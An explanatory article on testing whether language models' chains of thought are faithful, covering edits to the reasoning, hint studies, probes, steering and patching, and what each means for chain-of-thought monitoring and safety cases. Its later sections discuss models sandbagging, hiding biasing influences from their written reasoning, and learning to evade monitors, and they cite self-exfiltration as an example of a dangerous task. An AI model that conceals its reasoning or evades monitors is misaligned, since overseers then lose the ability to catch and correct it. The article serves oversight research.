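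The boxed chains may have come from harder questions, so the box may not explain the whole gap. The warning sign was that Qwen3-8B put about a quarter of its probability on tokens that weren't answer letters, compared with 5% for Qwen3-4B. Researchers can catch this kind of fault by recording that probability, counting how often the model picks each letter, and shuffling the order of the options.

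Requests for the same model can reach different systems. Schulz and colleagues used OpenRouter, which passes requests to various hosting companies. These hosts can run the same model with different software and at different numerical precision, which can change its accuracy. If unedited chains went to one host and edited chains to another, the difference between hosts would look like an effect of the edit. Schulz and colleagues fixed the host for most of their models but used OpenRouter's default routing for Claude Sonnet 5.

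Some interfaces may let a model reason where the researcher can't see it. A model given a damaged chain could then redo the problem out of sight and appear not to need the chain. In the no-chain run, hidden reasoning would raise the baseline and make the chain look less useful. Schulz and colleagues ran Gemini 3.5 Flash at its minimal reasoning setting and confirmed from the usage records that it produced no reasoning tokens. A strict limit on reply length is a weaker safeguard because the interface might not apply it to hidden reasoning.

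### An invented experiment

Suppose a researcher gives an open-weight model 500 arithmetic word problems and saves its chains of thought. The researcher cuts each chain just before the final calculation, so that none states the answer, then ends the reasoning there and makes the model answer immediately. In one run, the researcher changes the last intermediate value wherever it appears. In another, the researcher rewords the step containing that value but keeps the value itself.

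| Text in the reasoning section | Correct answers | Accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untouched chain | 395 | 79 |
| No chain | 150 | 30 |
| Filler of equal length | 155 | 31 |
| Paraphrased step | 390 | 78 |
| One wrong step | 225 | 45 |

The chain of thought raises the score by 49 points, and its length accounts for at most 1 of those points. Rewording the step lowers the score by about 1 point, so editing the text in general hurts performance little.

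The wrong step turned 180 correct answers into wrong ones and 10 wrong answers into correct ones. Because both runs used the same problems, the researcher can work from these changes alone:

difference = (180 − 10) ÷ 500 = 0.34

standard error = √(180 + 10 − (180 − 10)² ÷ 500) ÷ 500 ≈ 0.023

The drop is 34 points with a standard error of about 2.3, so the true effect on problems like these is probably between 29 and 39 points. If each run had used a different set of 500 problems, the standard error would have been about 2.9.

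Ballon et al. and Huang et al. both use McNemar's test to check whether such a difference could be due to chance. The test counts only the answers that changed. In Ballon et al.'s version, the statistic is (180 − 10)² ÷ (180 + 10), or about 152. Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time.

The test assumes that each pair of answers is independent. Ballon and colleagues ran every question three times and pooled the results, so their 36,096 pairs for MMLU-Pro come from 12,032 questions. This can make small differences look more certain than they are, such as the 0.8-point loss from random tokens that they report as highly significant for Qwen3-14B. Running many tests also raises the chance of false positives. Huang and colleagues ran 180 tests and expected about nine false positives, so they applied the Holm correction, which requires stronger evidence from each test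 as the number of tests grows.

The chain added 49 points, and the wrong step removed 34 of them, or 69%. Expressing the loss as a percentage makes it easier to compare tasks on which the chain adds different numbers of points. The 69% figure doesn't mean the model used its chain on 69% of the problems, since a wrong value can also mislead a model that would have answered correctly without a chain.

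### Counting the answers the wrong step implies

The researcher then counts how many of the 180 lost answers are exactly what the wrong step implies. If the edit changed 36 pens to 46 and the model then has to subtract 7, the implied answer is 39. Suppose 130 of the 180 match, while the same answers appear only twice when the chain is untouched. The model must then have calculated from the altered value in nearly all of those 130 cases. If only 15 match, the edit mostly caused other errors, even though accuracy fell by the same 34 points.

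This count is more informative than the drop because an answer can become wrong for many reasons. The model might guess, lose track of the problem, or write its reply in a form the scoring program can't read. But it has few ways to reach exactly 39 other than subtracting 7 from 46. Jia and Mu counted any wrong answer, and they acknowledge that in borderline cases the error may not have come from the altered step.

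If a model's answer matches the one implied by a wrong value in the prefilled reasoning, the match is strong evidence that the model used that value only if the answer is an unlikely guess and appears nowhere in the reasoning. A four-option question fails the first condition, and reasoning that states its conclusion may fail the second. Counting matches will also miss some cases where the model uses the wrong value but then makes a mistake of its own.

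Counting matches also lets the researcher use all 500 problems. Studies that measure lost accuracy often keep only the problems the model first got right, and those may not be typical. Suppose the answer also matches the altered step on 19 of the 105 problems the model got wrong with the untouched chain. The model then follows the edit on 149 of 500 problems (29.8%) overall, compared with 130 of 395 (32.9%) if the researcher keeps only the problems it first got right.

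Pan and Pan derive a formula for this gap. Let A be 1 when the answer follows the edit and 0 otherwise, and let C be 1 when the original answer was correct:

gap = Cov(A, C) ÷ P(C = 1)

In the invented example, the covariance is 0.26 − 0.298 × 0.79, or about 0.025. Dividing by 0.79 gives the 3.1-point gap. The gap disappears if the model is equally likely to follow the edit whether its original answer was right or wrong.

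Pan and Pan tested four models on arithmetic problems for which a program could compute the answer that each edit implied. Keeping only correct answers raised the score for all four, by 7.4 points for GLM-5.3. Differences in the number of editable operations accounted for 42.8% of that gap, and Pan and Pan don't explain the rest.

### What each condition rules out

| Condition | False conclusion it prevents |
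| --- | --- |
| Untouched chain put back | The edit caused a loss that really came from pasting text in or from answering again |
| No chain | The model ignores its chain, when it could answer these questions without one |
| Filler of equal length | The content of the chain helped, when the extra tokens did |
| Meaning-preserving edit | The wrong value changed the answer, when any edit would have |
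| Congruent transplant | The transplanted argument changed the answer, when any pasted reasoning would have |
| Edit that leaves the stated answer alone | The steps determined the answer, when the model copied the final line |

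## What does a fall in accuracy show about faithfulness, and what does it leave open?

Suppose that making one step wrong lowers accuracy by 34 points, rewording the step without changing its meaning doesn't, and most of the new wrong answers are the ones the altered step implies. The researcher can conclude that, for these questions and this way of eliciting an answer, the model's answers depend on the content of its chain of thought. This doesn't establish faithfulness, which also requires the chain to accurately represent how the model reached its answer.

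### What a drop leaves open

Suppose a model compares two job applicants by giving each one marks out of ten for experience and for references, then recommends the applicant with the higher total. A researcher changes one mark from 8 to 3, and the recommendation switches. This shows that the recommendation depends on the chain of thought, but the chain could still misrepresent how the model made the decision.

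The chain of thought could be incomplete. The model might also favour applicants who live nearby, and apply that preference only when it writes the recommendation. A large enough change to a mark in the chain would still reverse the recommendation. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) makes the general point that showing a model relies on its chain doesn't prove that it uses only the chain, or that all the relevant computation appears there.

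The words could also mean something different to the model than to a reader. During training, the model might have learned to write "worth a second look" about applicants it goes on to reject. Moving that phrase to the other applicant would then change the recommendation, even though most readers would take the phrase as praise. Encoded reasoning is the extreme case, since the answer can depend on every word of a chain that no reader understands.

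Finally, the chain could omit the reason for its own content. For example, an applicant's name could lead the model to write 8 for experience instead of 6, and that mark could then determine the result. Editing the marks can't reveal the name's influence, because the name has already affected what the model wrote. The researcher has to remove the name from the question instead, and then check whether the original chain mentioned it.

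### Influences that the chain omits

*Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* describes a hint study in which Turpin and colleagues (2023) added biasing features to prompts and found that models gave plausible explanations that never mentioned those features. Chen and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models with hints, and Jia and Mu report that the models acknowledged relying on a hint less than 20% of the time.

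*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) gives an example from AQuA's algebra problems. Llama-3.1-8B answered E without a hint. With a hint towards the correct option, B, it wrote a coherent derivation of B and never mentioned the hint.

The answer in such a case may still depend on the derivation. Angdembay and colleagues cite Zaman and Srivastava (2025), who found that hints a model never mentions can still affect its answer through the chain. An error-injection test could correctly show that the answer depends on that chain, even though someone reading the chain would get the wrong idea of why the model argued for B.

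A planted hint is artificial, so Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unfaithful chains on ordinary questions. They asked 15 models 4,834 pairs of yes-or-no questions in which the second question reversed the first. In one pair, the questions were whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, and whether the salt flat is south of the river. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered "no" to the first question 198 times out of 200 and to the second 126 times out of 200. In the example they print, it compared hemispheres in one chain and argued in the other that the comparison makes little sense across continents.

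Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair of questions as unfaithful only if the model's accuracy on the two differed by at least 50 percentage points and its errors matched its general lean towards "yes" or "no" on that type of question. The rate was 13.5% for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning switched on. These are old models, and Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that the wording of a question may instead change which facts the model recalls. A low rate doesn't establish faithfulness either, because consistent answers are necessary for it but not sufficient.

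### Necessary chains can omit them too

One defence of written reasoning is that these omissions happen only when the model can answer without its chain. On an easy question, it can pick the hinted answer at once and then write an argument to fit. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) explained the earlier failures this way and argued that a chain becomes monitorable when the model needs it.

*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) tested that argument on harder problems. In one, Qwen3-8B had to choose among ten thyroid diagnoses using 22 facts about a patient. The researchers removed one fact at a time and sampled up to 2,000 chains with and without it. They counted a chain as necessary if the model had less than a 1% probability of giving the correct diagnosis when forced to answer immediately.

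If the model is correct with probability p₁ when the fact is present and p₀ when it is absent, the fact must have influenced at least this share of the correct answers:

R = (p₁ − p₀) ÷ p₁

They then divided the share of correct chains that use the fact by R and capped the result at 1. Suppose the model is right 50% of the time with the fact and 40% without it, so R is 0.2. If only 1% of the correct chains use the fact, the score is 0.05.

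The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers with a necessary chain, and a field called "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. The chains almost never used either fact, so both scores were close to 0. Sex and age produced similar failures in a second medical task with 48 possible conditions. Another language model classified whether each chain used a fact, and its labels matched the researchers' 93% to 95% of the time.

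A second experiment tested whether these facts affected the answer through the chain. The researchers took chains written without the fact and stopped each one where the model had settled on an answer. They put the fact back into the prompt, kept the chain and its internal states fixed, and forced the model to answer. The fact's direct effect on the answer was only about 7% of its total effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine field. Most of the influence therefore passed through the text, although the text almost never mentioned the fact, as in the example of the applicant's name.

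The test for necessity compares the chain with no chain at all, so it doesn't separate the effect of the chain's content from the benefit of extra tokens. The omissions may also be less serious than they sound. A patient's sex could shift the emphasis slightly at many points, and no readable chain could list every such shift. Bürger and colleagues assume that a chain should mention any fact that raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 8 points, which is reasonable but a matter of judgment. They tested models only up to 31 billion parameters, and only on harmless tasks.

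### When accuracy does not fall

An unchanged answer is just as easy to misread, because the model may have corrected the altered step or never needed it, as in the example with the pens. For instance, a model might work out 99² + 99 + 1 in its chain of thought by first finding that 99² is 9,801. If a researcher changes that number to 9,701 and the model still answers 9,901, it may have used another method, such as calculating 99 × 100 + 1.

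The second route can also be in the chain. Suppose the model checks its work by writing that (100 − 1)² is 10,000 − 200 + 1, which is again 9,801. If the researcher deletes either calculation, the other still supplies the number. Removing one step at a time would suggest that neither matters, even if the model fails when both are gone.

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* shows how much the choice of edit matters when a model has a second route to the answer. The researchers either replaced the chain with dots or made it imply the opposite answer. The table gives the range across five small instruction-tuned models on four tasks, each with two possible answers.

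| Task | Answers changed by removing the chain (%) | Answers changed by a misleading chain (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spotting anachronisms | 2–14 | 52–78 |
| Logical deduction | 0–20 | 18–40 |
| Judging social behaviour | 0–2 | 10–38 |
| Plausibility of sports statements | 10–52 | 16–54 |

On anachronisms, the models could answer without a chain of thought, but they usually followed a chain that pointed to the other answer. Using only one test would therefore give an incomplete result, because removing the chain doesn't reveal how a different chain would affect the answer, and altering it doesn't reveal whether the models need one.

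The low figures for removal need careful interpretation because the tasks have only two options. A model that guesses keeps its correct answer half the time. If removing the chain changed 20% of the answers, the model might have been guessing on 40% of the questions.

### Necessary and sufficient steps

These two edits correspond roughly to two older ideas about causes. A cause is necessary if the effect would not have happened without it, and sufficient if introducing it would bring the effect about. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, adapt Judea Pearl's definitions to written reasoning. For a question q with correct answer y,

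sufficiency = P(A would be y with chain S | A was not y without it, q)

necessity = P(A would not be y with chain S′ | A was y with chain S, q)

A is the model's answer, and S′ is the chain S with one step replaced and everything after it rewritten. The first formula gives the probability that S would have corrected an answer the model got wrong with no chain or a faulty one. The second gives the probability that replacing the step would have made a correct answer wrong.

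Yu and colleagues illustrate the difference with the same sum, 99² + 99 + 1. A chain that squares 99, adds 99 and 1, and then repeats the whole calculation is sufficient, but the repetition is unnecessary. A chain that stops after squaring 99 contains a step the solution needs, but it isn't sufficient because the additions are missing. (The wording of these chains is invented, but the categories are theirs.)

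They also combine the two ideas into the probability that the answer is right with S and wrong with S′. If S always leads to the right answer, this simplifies to

1 − P(A = y | do(chain = S′))

So if 3 of 10 rewritten chains still succeed, the step scores 0.7. Yu and colleagues remove steps that score below a threshold. For Qwen-2.5-72B on GSM8K, this shortened the average chain from 114 words to 27, and accuracy rose from 90.0% to 97.0%. On MATH-500, the average chain went from 282 words to 169, and accuracy rose from 82.6% to 87.4%. The rise in accuracy is not very surprising, since the procedure uses the correct answers to choose which chains to prune. On AIME, the average length barely changed, from 531 words to 523, but the procedure prunes only chains that lead to the correct answer, and only about one AIME chain in six did. The small change therefore doesn't show that hard problems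 need every step.

By definition, a chain is sufficient only if it leads the model to the correct answer on a question it got wrong before it had the chain. The practical procedure drops the requirement of an earlier wrong answer and calls a chain sufficient whenever the model answers correctly with it. A model that can answer from the question alone would pass with almost any chain. To test sufficiency, researchers have to insert the chain on questions the model would otherwise get wrong. Testing necessity requires removing the chain on questions the model would otherwise answer correctly.

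The theorem by He and colleagues about erased chains concerns only necessity. Both properties describe how the answer would change, so neither shows that the steps describe the process that produced it, as faithfulness requires. In the thyroid experiment, the chain was necessary, but it left out the patient's sex.

### Is the 2023 score accuracy in disguise?

Lanham and colleagues treated an unchanged answer as a sign of post-hoc reasoning when they compared models of different sizes. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* repeated their measurement on the open model families Llama 2, Pythia and FLAN-T5. In Llama 2, as in the original study, larger models changed their answers less often.

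The smallest Pythia models also rarely changed their answers, but for a duller reason. They tended to pick the same letter whatever the question. To correct for this, the researchers shuffled the options, asked for an immediate answer again, and counted how often the model chose the same letter as before. The corrected score is

(share of answers that match with and without a chain) ÷ (share of letters that stay the same after shuffling)

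Accuracy explained 74% of the variation in the corrected score, compared with 2.5% in the original score. The researchers concluded that the measure may be too crude to capture faithfulness.

The correction itself probably creates part of that relationship. If a weak model always answers A, its letter never changes when the options are shuffled. If its answers match 95% of the time, its corrected score is 0.95 ÷ 1 = 0.95. A strong model picks options by their content, so with four options its letter stays the same after only about a quarter of the shuffles. If its answers match 90% of the time, its corrected score is 0.90 ÷ 0.25 = 3.6. Dividing by the share of unchanged letters therefore raises the scores of models that know the answers, whether or not their chains are faithful.

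The basic objection holds even without the correction, because two matching right answers are little evidence of whether the chain describes how the model reached them. The researchers add that a larger model may have learned during training what a smaller model has to write out. The larger model's chain might then accurately describe a calculation it can also do without writing it out.

Angdembay and colleagues found a worse problem at the level of single chains. They used FaithCoT-Bench, a collection of chains that people had labelled as faithful or unfaithful, and tested a common score based on deleting one step at a time. For a chain with T steps and an answer a, the score is

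(1 ÷ T) Σ |P(a | full chain) − P(a | chain without step i)|, summed over the steps i

A higher step-deletion score should mean a more faithful chain. AUROC here is the probability that a randomly chosen faithful chain scores higher than a randomly chosen unfaithful one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the step-deletion score gave 0.349, so it tended to rank unfaithful chains above faithful ones. Among chains with correct answers, the faithful ones had an average score of 0.230 and the post-hoc ones 0.405.

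They suggest that a model can work out the answer again when a step is missing if it has really solved the problem, but not if it has built an argument around an answer, in which case its answer depends more on the written reasoning. If that is right, reaching the answer without the missing step is sometimes a sign of sound reasoning, and a large fall in confidence can be a sign of rationalisation.

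People made those labels, and Jacovi and Goldberg warn that human judgement may measure how convincing a chain is rather than how faithful it is. But the score was also reversed on a separate set of chains that Angdembay and colleagues labelled by testing whether a hint had changed the answer. That test doesn't depend on anyone's impression of the text.

These labels also overlapped with accuracy, since 69% of the unfaithful chains ended in a wrong answer. Marking every wrong answer as unfaithful gave an AUROC of 0.696, better than any of the purpose-built scores. Only a language model prompted to judge the chains scored higher, at 0.782. A researcher who validates a new faithfulness score should therefore report results separately for right and wrong answers.

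### Finding the answer before the chain

Editing the reasoning text shows what happens when the words change, but it can't directly show whether the model had an answer in its internal state before it wrote anything. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* looked for such an answer with a probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's internal state.

The researchers recorded the model's state at the last token before the chain began. They averaged the states separately for questions the model later answered "yes" and "no", then subtracted one average from the other to get a direction, w. The probe scores a new question by how closely its state points along w. On most tasks it predicted the model's final answer with an AUROC (here, the chance of ranking a "yes" above a "no") of more than 0.9. The AUROC was at least 0.988 for every model on anachronisms, but only 0.69 to 0.88 on logical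 deduction, where a chain improved accuracy most.

A successful prediction doesn't mean that the model has made up its mind. The state might contain the fact that iPhones didn't exist in 1945, and that fact would predict the answer whether the model used it immediately or reached it through the chain. So the researchers also steered the models, by adding a multiple of w to the internal state at every token the model wrote:

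new state = old state + α × w

Steering often flipped correct answers to wrong ones, more often than steering of the same size in random directions. The models' reasoning changed along with their answers. In one case, steering led a model to write that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, which supported the answer it was about to give. In other cases, the model stated correct premises and then drew a conclusion that didn't follow.

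Editing the text can't produce this evidence, because the researcher supplies the altered step, whereas a steered model writes the false premise itself. The second kind of response, in which the written reasoning doesn't lead to the answer, is more informative about how the model got there. However, the researchers kept steering while the model wrote its answer, so some answers may have flipped because steering acted directly on the final word. They acknowledge this, and stopping at the end of the chain would help separate that direct effect from the effect of steering the reasoning.

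The result also didn't hold for GPT-OSS-20B, the one reasoning model the researchers tested. The probe worked well only on anachronisms, and steering had a negligible effect even there. The researchers suggest that reasoning models decide more during the chain of thought, but one model is weak evidence, and the steering method may not have suited it.

On anachronisms, the probe could predict the model's answers almost perfectly, yet a misleading chain changed those answers more than half the time. So a model can have an answer available at the start and still change it because of the reasoning in its chain.

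### Comparing the model with a reader

*Reasoning Theater*, a paper from Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of neural networks, tracks the answer through the whole chain of thought and examines when a reader could have known it. At each point in the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, the researchers compared three predictions of the answer. They read the model's internal state with a probe, made the model answer immediately, and had a second language model guess the answer from the text so far.

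On MMLU's easier questions, which mostly test recall, the probe and the forced answer were well above chance from the start, while the reader lagged. On the harder science questions in GPQA Diamond, all three started low and improved together. Goodfire calls the gap between the reader and the other two "performative" reasoning, and stresses that the term doesn't imply deception. Larger models reached their answers earlier than smaller ones on the same MMLU questions.

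Tests that edit the text don't compare the model with a reader. Early answering can show that a model is able to give an answer after the first tenth of its chain, but the text might already have stated that answer. If a reader given the same text can't tell what the answer is, the model has information that its chain hasn't yet revealed, and a monitor reading along couldn't tell either.

Goodfire also used the probe to end the reasoning once the probe's confidence reached 95%. This cut DeepSeek-R1's token use by 68% on MMLU while keeping 97% of its accuracy, and by 33% on GPQA Diamond with no loss of accuracy. Much of the text on easy questions was therefore unnecessary for accuracy, but an error in that text could still have changed the model's answer, for the same reason as on anachronisms.

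### Moving a state without its words

Patching copies an internal state from one run of a model into another, which separates the state from the words around it. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* patched states from written chains of thought into runs that asked for only the answer. Llama 3.1 8B solved 8.7% of GSM8K problems when it answered directly and 84.6% with a chain of thought. At least one patch led to the correct answer on 99.5% of the problems, including nearly all of those where the original chain had gone wrong.

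The figure sounds stronger than it is, because the researchers tried patching every token at about half of the layers. For a chain of 150 tokens in a 32-layer model, that gives 2,400 attempts at one problem. To check that the content of the patch mattered, they replaced the successful patches with random vectors of the same size, and only 20.7% still produced the correct answer.

What the patches carried is less clear. After many of them, the model wrote out its reasoning despite the instruction to give only an answer. Patches succeeded 62.5% of the time when a full written solution followed and 10.8% when just an answer followed, which is close to the model's 8.7% with no patch. Patches from the first quarter of the chain, before most of the arithmetic, also worked best. A patch may often have carried the start of a plan, or just a tendency to reason in writing, and the model then worked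 out the answer in the new chain. That would also explain how a patch from a failed chain could succeed, since the model was attempting the problem again.

The cleaner evidence comes from runs where the model could write fewer than 25 tokens after the patch, too few for most full solutions. Patches from the end of the chain worked best in these runs, though the researchers had to search at least 50 combinations of token and layer to find them. Late states seem to contain information close to the answer, which replacing the text couldn't have established.

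### What this means for monitoring

The results on hard questions support the more hopeful view in the debate, that a monitor may be able to read a model's intermediate results when the task forces the model to write them down. Emmons and colleagues distinguish reasoning that does the computation from reasoning that rationalises an answer the model already has. In their experiments, monitors performed well when the model needed its chain of thought.

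Schulz (2025), in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, builds on this distinction. A safety case is an organised argument that an AI system probably won't cause a catastrophe. In the one Schulz proposes, developers would first show that without its chain of thought, the model can't carry out a dangerous task, such as copying itself out of the company's servers. They would then show that a monitor catches any written reasoning that makes the task possible.

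A safety case that relies on monitoring the chain of thought doesn't need the chain to be completely faithful. The model can write irrelevant steps or do harmless work without writing it down, as long as it can't plan a dangerous act without the monitor noticing. A fall in accuracy that shows the model relies on its chain is therefore closer to what a safety case needs than to what someone needs to explain a decision.

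The first part calls for testing the model without a chain of thought, and Schulz describes two ways this test can go wrong. The model may reason in its visible reply after the researchers have closed the reasoning section, which makes it look more capable without a chain than it is. Or the researchers may underestimate what it can do silently, for instance because they gave it no filler tokens or it underperformed on purpose. The second mistake is more dangerous because it would lead developers to rely on monitoring the chain of thought when the model can do the task without one. This is a practical concern because recent models perform better with filler tokens.

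The second part depends on the model being unable to hide its reasoning in the text. Emmons and colleagues tested this by giving models increasing help to evade a monitor, from an explanation of the monitor and suggested strategies to reinforcement learning against it. According to Schulz, enough of that training let the models evade the monitor completely. So a chain of thought can be necessary and still become unreadable if training rewards concealment.

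Jia and Mu found that on easy tasks, the models they tested mostly ignored altered steps, so monitoring the text reveals little about what drives the answer. On hard tasks, the models followed the wrong steps. Monitoring is therefore needed most on these tasks, but there is also the least time to intervene before the model commits to the result. A faulty tool output or malicious document that enters the chain can affect the answer just as the wrong steps did.

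Their first claim is too strong if it means that chains on easy tasks are worthless, because a model can ignore an edit to a chain that accurately described its work. They accept that their method can't rule this out. Their second claim is right about how errors spread, but the time left to intervene depends on the system. If software holds back each action until a monitor has read the whole chain, the monitor can still stop a plan that took thousands of tokens to write. A monitor has much less time when an agent acts every few seconds or a user sees the answer immediately. A monitor that looks for harmful intentions would also miss an unintentional arithmetic error, however far it spreads.

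The two sides are partly discussing different dangers. A monitor that looks for a long, explicit plan benefits when the model needs its chain of thought. A monitor meant to catch unintentional mistakes has the problem Jia and Mu describe. A monitor meant to detect a hidden bias can fail even when the model needs its chain of thought, as happened with the patient's sex.

Bürger and colleagues explain this difference by distinguishing four levels of dependence on the chain. At the lowest, the model can reach its answer without the chain. At the second, it needs the chain to reach the answer but could apply the bias separately. At the third, the bias can act only through the chain, though it may be spread thinly over many steps. At the highest, the model must devote a run of consecutive steps mainly to what the monitor is meant to detect. They think Emmons and colleagues probably tested the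 highest level, and they expect chains to become monitorable there if the run is long enough.

Planning an escape from a company's servers might well require such a run, but favouring one supplier over another or deliberately doing badly on a test might not. Bürger and colleagues leave it to future work to measure which level real misbehaviour needs, so developers can't yet use a large load-bearing gap on a mathematics benchmark to determine which of these behaviours a monitor would catch.
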